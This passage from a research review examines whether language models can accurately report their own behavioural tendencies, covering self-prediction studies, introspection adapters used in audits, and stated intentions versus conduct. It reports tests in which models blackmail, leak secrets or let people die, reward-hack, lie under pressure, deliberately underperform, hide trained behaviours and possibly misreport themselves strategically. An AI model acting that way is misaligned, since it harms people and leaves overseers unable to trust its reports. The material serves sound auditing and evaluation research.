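| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
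|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Effect of an applicant's demographics on decisions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Capability | Correct exam answers | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer for points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
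| τ² transfer | Handing a customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On average, the generic question did at least as well as the question about the model itself, and the 95% interval for the difference includes an advantage of at most 0.03 for the latter. Individual figures in the table are less certain, especially for the two airline evaluations, which have only seven conditions per model. In the airline tests and the other long tasks, the model saw only the opening of the interaction, so it may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee. DiscrimEval is a fairer test because it has a large model-specific share and the model could see everything that defined each case. The question about the model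 itself had no advantage there either.

The 0.35 for other models partly reflects their number, since averaging many forecasts cancels some of their errors. Comparing single forecasters avoids this. Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against the conduct of every model. The answers correlated 0.27 with the model's own conduct and 0.25 with other models' conduct, an advantage of only 0.02.

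The wording might have hidden a difference, because even the question about AI agents in general described the situation using "you". The model might have answered it by imagining itself in that situation. The researchers rewrote the material in the third person for six models. When the models could see the test items, the scores were 0.37 for the question about the model itself and 0.38 for the generic question. When they had only a description, the scores were 0.07 and 0.06.

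One result does suggest simulation. In preliminary data, when models saw exam questions and predicted how a named rival would perform on them, their predictions matched their own results (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21). Reading a question seems to engage a model's own way of solving it, even when the model is predicting another model's performance. This would be a kind of privileged information, but the model doesn't treat it as information about itself. The related advantage for self-prediction on these questions almost disappeared in the final data, so the effect may be fragile.

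### A bias in the model's favour

Naming the model did not make the predictions more accurate, but it did shift them. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and models given the exact items predicted rates 9 points lower. On exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Predictions hardly shifted on DiscrimEval, where the researchers scored a signed difference between groups of applicants and neither direction would make the model look better. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

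The pattern resembles the one Epley and Dunning found in students, who expected to behave better than their peers. The models may show it partly because they often answer questions about their own conduct with a policy, such as "I would not", and a rate of exactly zero, but estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. A stated policy is closer to a decision made on the spot than to a report of a tendency. In the wording experiment, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the generic question.

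Explaining the test more fully could make a model's predictions about itself worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that its average reward-hacking rate would be 75%. When the description of the test described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

However, models' lower predictions for themselves are not always less accurate. On the plain description of reward hacking, their predictions for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the generic question had less overall bias but a slightly larger average error, 27 points compared with 25. The generic question with the exact items, which Blandfort and Pawar recommend, had an average bias of only −2 points, but its average error was 24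 points, about the same as the 23 points for the question about the model itself.

The models may also know more than they admit. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model sees a list of behaviours and says only how many of them it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without requiring the model to admit to it. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with conduct. Less formal wording, such as slang, produced informative admissions from only one model, on one evaluation. These checks make concealment less likely, but the researchers concede that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

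### Asking and watching in the most extreme scenarios

The agentic misalignment evaluation puts a model in charge of a company's email and gives it a reason to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Its 24 conditions vary the model's goal and the threat it faces. Plain self-reports had a correlation of 0.19 with conduct, their highest on any evaluation, but the predicted rates were 33 points too low. Showing models the complete scenario, including the emails, did not help, and most still predicted rates of about zero.

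Watching the models worked much better. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a short description of each condition, ran the tested model in them, and counted how often it misbehaved. These counts correlated at 0.56 with behaviour in the original evaluation (95% interval 0.46 to 0.68). They had not tuned any settings on this evaluation, so the result does not come from choosing the best of many methods afterwards.

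The correlation fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer also saw the original emails. The new scenarios looked like an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led to misconduct. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the lethal scenario, although their misconduct rates in the original ran as high as 85%. The short description had apparently led the writer to focus on the moment of decision.

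Watching is not a general solution, though. Across all nine evaluations, the counts from new scenarios correlated with conduct at only 0.14 on average, below the 0.24 for self-predictions with the exact items. Watching also works only if someone can write scenarios that create the right pressure.

### Signals that survive, and cases the test leaves out

Blandfort and Pawar used partial correlations to test whether a model's predictions still tracked its conduct after accounting for the average behaviour of other models. Plain self-report added no detectable predictive value. Predictions made when the model was shown the exact items added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12 overall, 0.15 for demographic bias and 0.21 for sycophancy. The demographic bias result came from a planned test, but the sycophancy result did not. Either could reflect self-knowledge, but a model that reads the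 items well might also notice something general about them that the average behaviour of this particular group of models does not capture.

The model-specific share also depends on which models are compared. Adding close relatives of a model to the comparison group would make more of its behaviour count as shared, leaving less for self-knowledge to explain. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the share to rank the evaluations, not as an exact measure of what a model could know.

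The evidence that scale makes no difference is weaker than the evidence against self-knowledge in general. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, larger models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports, but the correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance in such a small group. Where reasoning clearly improved the larger models' self-reports, it also improved their predictions for AI agents in general. Lindsey's injection results were strongest in the most capable models, but nothing comparable has appeared for rates of behaviour.

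The method also can't score a model that never misbehaves in the tests. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no misconduct in any of the 24 misalignment conditions, with 20 runs of each. If such a model predicts 0% throughout, it is right about those runs, but the researchers had to leave it out because a correlation can't be calculated when the rate of misconduct never varies. Seeing no misconduct in 20 runs is also weak evidence about rare behaviour, since even a model with a true rate of 14% in one condition would show none about 5% of the time.

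Evaluation awareness may also have masked misconduct in these tests, and the controls cannot detect it.

### Why one output is easier to predict than a rate

Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost none, but the two studies asked models to predict different things. Binder and colleagues asked for details such as the second letter of the model's next word, which a model can predict by simulating itself once. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates, which depend on many situations and on how often chance leads to each outcome in them.

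Success at predicting individual responses does not guarantee success at estimating how often a behavior occurs, or vice versa. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of abandoning its correct answer on each law question. If it always predicted its most likely response, which is to stand firm, it would be right 70% of the time but would put its rate of abandoning correct answers at zero. Conversely, a chess player may know that they lose about a third of their games without being able to say which ones.

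The need to combine many cases can't explain all of the weak results, because when the models saw the exact items, they predicted their behaviour one item at a time and the researchers did the averaging. The models still had to foresee their first answer, the user's objection and their reaction to it, or the course of a much longer task, and they often had to predict behaviour that reflected badly on them. They had also received no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were poor at predicting even single outputs before such training. Training on single outputs may not be enough, since Blandfort and Pawar found that it made models much better at that task but hardly any better at predicting their rates.

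## Can training give a model knowledge of its own dispositions?

Language models ordinarily get no feedback on whether their statements about themselves are true. When Plunkett and colleagues gave models this feedback, the models reported more accurately on preferences that the feedback had not covered. But the researchers had instilled all of those preferences in the same way. A developer looking for an unknown tendency needs self-reports that stay accurate when the tendency has a different origin.

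### One adapter for many models

Shenoy and colleagues tried to train this more general ability. They made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own small adapter that gave it a known behaviour. For instance, one copy always chose the cheapest home, and another added mistakes only when someone asked it to correct spelling. For most behaviours, they instructed the original model to act in the desired way, discarded the replies that didn't comply, and trained the copy on the rest.

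They then trained a second adapter, the introspection adapter, which is the same for every copy. If W stands for the original weights, Δᵢ for the adapter that gives copy i its behaviour, and A for the introspection adapter, the full model is

W + Δᵢ + A,

and only A changes at this stage. The researchers asked each copy general questions, such as whether it had unusual characteristics that it displayed only for certain prompts. They trained A so that the copy answered with a true description of itself. W, A and the questions are the same for every copy, so only Δᵢ can determine which description is right, and A has to turn some effect of Δᵢ into words.

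In the last stage, they graded reports from held-out copies and used direct preference optimisation to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones. They could then add A to a new copy and ask it about a behaviour that the training had not covered.

AuditBench was a hard test of this, using 56 models that had hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and had also been trained not to confess. A language model acting as an auditing agent questions each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter on its own produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

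The adapter did less well with a model that had one hidden aim behind many behaviours. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the adapter and only 2 without it. But the answers given with the adapter never mentioned that the model was trying to get high scores from a reward model. The adapter had learned from copies with one behaviour each, which may be why it revealed separate behaviours but not the aim that connects them.

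Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform on tests. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that have no such behaviour. The difference could alert an auditor, but the answers did not describe the particular behaviour correctly.

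Larger models benefited more. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training also helped, but mainly with behaviours similar to those in training. Training on seven categories instead of one raised the largest model's rate on these behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, its rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

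### What the adapter may be reading

A tendency from ordinary training would already be in the original model before anyone copied it. To test whether an adapter could find such a tendency, Shenoy and colleagues used an AuditBench model as their original. They made copies with further behaviours, trained an adapter to report only those, and then asked the AuditBench model about itself. They did this for two hidden behaviours, which the model reported in 8% and 10% of its answers. When they instead added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

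The older behaviour was present in every copy but absent from every correct answer, so the training pushed the adapter towards leaving it out. Even 8% is therefore more than one might expect, since neither model had disclosed anything when questioned directly without an adapter. However, both behaviours came from fine-tuning: giving uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and writing code that simply contained the expected test answers. A tendency from ordinary training might leave much less for an adapter to detect.

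*Would this change your answer?* supports this worry with tests of three other tools, which read a model's activations and had all helped auditors find implanted quirks. None of them helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the natural behaviour of two open models better than it could from the transcript alone. Narrow fine-tuning often adds content to the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word the model is hiding, and an auditor can look for that content. A natural behaviour usually depends on some feature of the prompt, so the activations may contain nothing that looks out of place. The experiment did not include introspection adapters, but they may also rely on content unrelated to the prompt.

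The adapters also produce many false reports. When applied to the original model, an adapter often makes it report behaviours from the adapter's own training set. Results also depend on the mix of copies used in training. When Shenoy and colleagues included copies with harmless behaviours, the average rate at which AuditBench models reported misaligned behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapters draw out knowledge the models already have. They cite as evidence that adding a single vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B multiplied the rate of correct reports by about 2.4. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense. Whether the reports are the model's own is also debatable, since the model can't give them reliably without the added part, and Geiping counts them as only partly its own. This may not matter to an auditor, because a useful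 test need not involve a self-report. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) detect hidden tendencies, including one to argue against shutdown, from how readily a model learns to show them openly.

### A record that training makes out of date

Training a model to describe itself without an added component must change the same weights that produce its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar observed the effects of this when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. They showed each model several example questions of one kind and trained it to state how many of 100 such questions it would answer "Yes". They then measured its behaviour again.

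They scored the models on the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This gap varies a great deal between models. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its gaps across 40 new categories of question.

| Model | Before training | After training, new conduct | After training, old conduct | Average change in the gap |
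|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

After training on records of their own behavior, all four models were better at predicting themselves. But their behavior also changed, so the records were out of date by the time the models had learned them. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A fixed point is a value that a process leaves unchanged, and here it would be a model whose behavior still matches its record after training on that record.

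An obvious remedy is to repeat the process. The developer measures the new conduct, goes back to the original model, and trains it on the new record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 60% of cases, that it learns to report exactly the rate in its record, and that training it to report a rate of r% changes its real rate to

f(r) = 10 + 0.5r.

| Round | Rate in the record, which the model reports | Real rate after training | Error |
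|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 4 | 25% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |

The error halves each time, and the sequence approaches 20%, the only rate for which f(r) = r. Near a fixed point like this, the errors shrink if changing the label by one point changes the real rate by less than one point in either direction, and grow if it changes the real rate by more. With f(r) = 88 − 1.2r, for example, the fixed point is 40%, but a model that starts at 50% goes to 28%, then 54.4%, then 22.7%, moving further away each time. Something like this might happen if learning to say that it often misbehaves makes a model much more careful.

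Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, so they measured the first error but not the slope. They conclude that the less a model's conduct changes, the closer it comes to a fixed point, which is reasonable for that round. But a model can still converge after a large change. If training always shifted the conduct to the same new rate, whatever the labels were, the slope would be zero and the second record would be exactly right.

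Their account of Llama is harder to reconcile with the table. They write that Llama, whose conduct changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. Yet Llama's predictions fitted its new conduct much better than its old conduct, and Qwen was the only model whose predictions clearly fitted its old conduct better. Llama's self-description seems to have changed along with its conduct, although the labels described the old conduct.

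### Self-descriptions that follow the conduct

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, set out to study this effect. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain which parts of a prompt affect its answer. In one task, the model saw an exam question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanations came from the model's behaviour before training, and the researchers never updated them. The training minimised

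(error in the explanations) + λ × (drift in the conduct),

where the drift is how far the model's answers to ordinary prompts have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it.

The model's behaviour still drifted a little. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that might flatter the user, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old model better.

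Guo and colleagues tested whether the explanation used the same computation as the answer by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across the layers and positions they tried, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence of grounding, because changing what produced the answer also changed the explanation.

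Training on a somewhat outdated record of a model's behavior can therefore teach it to describe its current behavior, provided that the record and the behavior stay close during training. Guo and colleagues report one result, from varying the learning rate, that conflicts with this simple account, and they suspect that other factors matter too. The explanations in their study each concerned a single answer to a prompt the model could see, so none required the model to know how often it behaves a certain way across many prompts.

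Blandfort and Pawar found little sign that the ability spreads to such rates. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its next response, its accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its plain self-reports and its behaviour in their evaluations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Training on rates improved some self-reports about rates, but the gains did not extend consistently from one evaluation to another, and the models were no better at predicting their behaviour from the exact test items.

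Even a real gain in the accuracy of self-reports may not reflect self-knowledge, because fine-tuning may make a model's behaviour more typical, so that a general description of AI assistants fits it better. After training on rates, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias rose by 0.41. The correlation between the other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14.

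### Better predictions without privileged access

More varied training examples might produce a more general ability. *Would this change your answer?* describes CHIVE, an automated way to collect them. CHIVE samples a model's replies to real users' prompts. An investigating model then picks out an unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

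In counterfactual prediction training, a model receives its own reply and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer comes from making the edit and sampling new replies. After about 37,000 such examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, both models predicted new cases much better. They also improved on prompts from a different source and on questions about hints, which the training had not included. On the new cases they did about as well as Opus 4.8 working from the same transcripts.

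The change was clearest in Qwen3-8B's answers about users' opinions. Before training, it always answered that its moral judgement would change if the user had not stated an opinion. Afterwards it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. On exam questions with hints, it still answered that the hint mattered in 53% of the cases where it did not.

None of this required privileged access, since cross-trained models did equally well with the same examples. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) interprets its own results similarly. Reinforcement learning made models' self-reports more accurate, but tests of transfer between models suggested that they had become better at modelling behaviour, and there was no direct evidence that they had access to its causes. Changes in a model's behaviour during training do not seem to explain why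 models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In one variant of the CHIVE training, a penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its predictions were no better.

*Would this change your answer?* describes earlier findings on hints as mixed, saying that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access and Li and colleagues found some. The description of Binder and colleagues' result is fair for the "Are you sure?" task, but their study did find an advantage in predicting details of short outputs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* overstates that advantage by calling it privileged access to "behavioral tendencies".

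*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports privileged access on three tasks, one of which is predicting the effect of removing part of a prompt. But the trained models explain a frozen copy of the original model, so strictly they are not explaining themselves. In the main task, models described what activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. That gap looks like privileged access, but two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.

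The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64 when the mapping from the smaller model's activations to its own started from random values, but 74 when the researchers trained the mapping beforehand. Similar internal representations seem to matter more here than being the same model. This fits the objection of Song and colleagues that a model may appear to have special knowledge of itself only because no other model is as similar to it.

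*Would this change your answer?* found no advantage on a broader version of the hint task with the same pair of models, and it offers two explanations. Effects of this kind may be fragile, or a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves, which takes longer when the cases are varied, before it starts to use internal information.

### Quantities that exist in one forward pass

Geiping trained models to report facts that are easier to check. Some language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One can ask such a model which expert its router ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat", then check the answer against a software record of what the router did. The model can't get the answer from the text, and a random guess among 256 experts is right less than 0.4%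 of the time.

The model learned to report its choice of expert and several other quantities, such as its third most likely next token, but not how much of the routing weight went to the top expert. The ability to report routing carried over to longer conversations than those in training, and even to questions about the routing behind the model's previous answer about routing.

The correct answers used as training labels have to come from the current model, because every training step changes the weights and may change the routing. Suppose the router chose expert 40 for "cat" when someone recorded the label, but now chooses expert 112. Since nothing in the current routing indicates 40, the model can only learn to give that answer by associating it with the word or its context, which teaches it to ignore its internal state. Geiping therefore took each label from the current weights during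 the training step. He also gave less weight to examples that a simple table of words and their usual answers could solve. When an internal quantity changed during training, the trained models mostly reported its new value.

Guo and colleagues could rely on old labels because their penalty kept the model's behavior, and therefore most of the labels, much the same. Geiping used a similar penalty on the model's outputs, but the internal quantities still changed considerably because a model can produce nearly the same text using different experts.

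These reports are imperfect. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can determine which one the router chooses. In these cases, the models usually named one of the two but could not tell which one the router had chosen. They may be estimating the choice from the information that reaches the router rather than detecting the choice itself. Geiping's definition of proprioception allows for this because it does not require a separate monitoring circuit.

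A rate of behaviour has no such convenient label. If labelling a 3% tendency takes about 1,000 runs, updating the label 100 times as the model changes would take 100,000. Penalising drift takes much less compute, and it should suit dispositions better than routing because a disposition concerns what the model does. But the penalty in the CHIVE experiment covered ordinary chat, where a rare trigger context would seldom occur. A model could keep its everyday behaviour and still change how it acts in the situation the developer wants it to describe.

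## Does a stated intention or preference carry over into later conduct?

A model might not need to know how often it behaves a certain way if it knows what it intends to do. An intention is a present state, like an injected thought, but it concerns future action, so it is the most likely link between what a model can report now and how it will act later. In Lindsey's experiment with prefilled answers, only a sentence or two separated the intention from the act, but a developer usually wants to know what a model will do in a conversation that has not started.

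### What an intention needs in order to last

A developer can learn about a model's later conduct from its stated intention only if three things are true. First, the intention must be real, meaning that "I intend to refuse" expresses something that could guide the model's actions and is not just a sentence that suits the conversation. Second, the intention must last until it is time to act. Third, it must govern what the model does then, even if the task or the user gives the model reason to act otherwise.

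A model's stated intention usually ends with the conversation unless someone saves it in a file that the model reads later. Without that record, the statement has no influence on what the model does in later conversations, and the two match only if the model's weights happen to shape both in the same way.

When a model states an intention and then has to act in the same conversation, it reads its own statement, which can influence what it does. In a new conversation, it acts without that statement in its context. If an experimenter asks about the intention and tests the behavior in one conversation, a good match between them does not show that the model knew anything about how it would act in a new one.

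### One conversation or two

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, built an experiment around the difference between broad traits and specific intentions. Earlier studies had mostly given models the Big Five, a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as agreeableness. *The Personality Illusion*, by several of the same researchers, found that models' answers did not reliably predict their behaviour. But broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's intentions to do a specific thing in a specific setting predict their actions much better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

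The new experiment used all eight combinations of three either-or choices. The questionnaire was either the Big Five or one based on the theory of planned behaviour, which asks whether the respondent approves of a specific action, feels pressure to do it, has control over it and intends to do it. The model completed the questionnaire and the test in either one conversation or two. The researchers varied the model's circumstances either through technical settings (temperature, random seed and a short system prompt) or by assigning it one of 30 characters, such as a former Olympic discus thrower.

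Eleven models took four tests. In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over for a growing reward, at the risk of a penalty. In the sycophancy test, they judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged them again after the user suggested the opposite answer. In the honesty test, they answered factual questions and gave their confidence in each answer, twice. In the implicit bias test, they sorted words under the names of social groups. Each item about intentions stated one of two policies, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" in the card game. The models received no instruction to act as they had answered.

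The table gives the correlations between self-reports and conduct under the technical settings. The last column shows how well a model's conduct in one set-up predicted its conduct in the other.

| Test | Self-report used | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
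| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 excluding the implicit bias test, which is in the human range. The Big Five predicted almost nothing on the other three tests, even within one conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07. In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across the tests. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

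### Questions that change the conduct

The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the test followed in the same conversation, but their conduct differed more between the two cases, as these averages show.

| Earlier in the conversation | Answers changed to suit the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Items about judging independently, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
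| Items about deferring when uncertain, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

A developer who gave these models a questionnaire about independent judgement and then tested them in the same conversation would have concluded that they never defer to users. Without the questionnaire, they deferred more than half the time. The questionnaire acted as a fink, since it removed the tendency it was meant to measure.

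Even calling this consistency with one's own words may overstate the influence of the model's answers. Every item named the policy, so the phrase "independent judgement" was in the context whatever rating the model gave. Switching from one policy to the other moved the models' conduct on the dilemmas by an average of 7.5 standard deviations, but their ratings of the policy by only 0.9. Across settings, the strength of a model's preference for independence over deference was almost uncorrelated with the change in its conduct (−0.02). The wording of the questions probably caused much of that change. An experimenter could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the model's ratings with the opposite ones.

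The card game gives better evidence that an intention can guide action. When a model stated a stronger preference for seeking gains over avoiding losses, the number of cards it turned over differed more between the two policies, with a correlation of 0.46. But the model stated its preference and played the game in the same conversation, so it could read what it had said.

Honesty is the main case in which a positive relation remained after the separation. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to a common cause, training that shaped both the statement and the conduct. Most of the relation comes from three models, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others had 0.15 or less. The researchers call the result provisional, partly because the two honesty policies are not opposites. A common cause is also compatible with causal bypassing, since training could have taught a model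 to endorse careful confidence ratings and, separately, to give them.

The stated intentions may have made no difference to implicit bias, although the negative figures look as if good intentions made the models worse. The models sorted words in nearly the same way whatever came before, and when Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched settings under the two policies, the relation was weakly positive (0.16). They suggest a more complicated explanation, that training gave the models a strong stated opposition to bias as well as stereotyped associations, which it failed to remove.

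Assigning a model a character, with the same description opening both conversations, made its self-reports more repeatable in 75% of the combinations of model and test. But it did not produce agreement between self-reports and conduct in any model that lacked it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

The model may not have been reporting real intentions, because it was instructed to answer as a participant in a study and not to mention being an AI. It may instead have supplied the intentions of an imagined human volunteer. A questionnaire written for language models avoids some of this problem, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tried one with 300 items on habits such as hedging and refusing too often, and the models' answers tracked their behaviour only for verbosity.

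### Preferences predict advice better than effort

A preference is further from action than an intention, because a model can prefer an outcome without planning to act on it. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

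Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured preferences and behaviour in separate queries (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026), so a match could not come from the model reading its earlier answer. They asked five unnamed models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and to rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 or 0.92.

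The models' preferences predicted their advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less.

The researchers then gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relation. In the model with the strongest relation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients. One model refused questions more often for recipients it disliked, and another did so for recipients it liked. On longer tasks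 that required tools, including computer security challenges, preferences had no detectable effect, but that test used only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small effect.

The successes can be explained without a lasting state, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and the same weights will tend to answer both the same way. The request for advice also included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Working harder for a favoured recipient is a different kind of act, and Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override any effect of preference on effort. None of the models had said that it would work less hard for a recipient it disliked, so the weak results on effort do not show that a model acted against a stated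 intention.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others and for the environment when researchers elicited their preferences directly than when the models played strategic games. In the games, they favoured their own payoff more than those preferences predicted. Their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another.

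### How much of the gap comes from the method of asking?

A mismatch between stated and revealed preferences can also come from forcing a model to state a preference it does not have. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They inferred a second ranking of the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The usual method requires the model to pick one side every time, while the alternative also lets it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

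Suppose a model strongly favours truthfulness over creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect. If it must choose between the latter two, something irrelevant may decide the answer, and their order in the resulting ranking won't reflect a preference. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed many such comparisons and brought the stated ranking much closer to the choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

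When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so often that there were too few choices left to rank their values. A correlation near zero here is therefore weak evidence that a model acts against its values. The model may have no fixed order of values to report, in which case "Depends" is the accurate answer.

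Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether models are more likely to act on a statement when it is kept in view. They put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. A few models' choices moved closer to their stated ranking, but many moved further away, including those of all the Claude models. In the sycophancy test, by contrast, a few lines about independence almost eliminated deference. Perhaps a model can apply "use independent judgement" directly to the next dilemma, whereas with a list of 16 values it has to work out which ones are at stake and how much each matters.

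A model may not know what controls its choice even while it is choosing. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other respects, and name the attribute that mattered most. They estimated from earlier choices how heavily each model weighed each attribute. These estimates predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. But the models named the attribute that mattered most according to these estimates only 61% of the time.

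Some of these mismatches may be errors in the estimates, which got about one choice in five wrong. A second comparison does not depend on the estimates being correct. Freedman and Toni showed the model the same options in a fresh conversation and asked it only to score how decisive each attribute was. Its top-scoring attribute also matched the estimates 61% of the time, so having just made the choice gave the model no apparent advantage in explaining it. A model that says it will put safety first may therefore be wrong about what will decide its choice, even if it is trying to follow its own policy.

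### Forecasts can be false and commitments can be broken

"I will not change my answer just to please the user" can be a forecast or a commitment. If the model later gives in, a forecast turns out to be false because the model was wrong about itself, while a commitment is broken and the fault is in the later conduct. Someone can make both at once and have them conflict, as when Sartre's gambler resolves to stop but still expects to gamble again.

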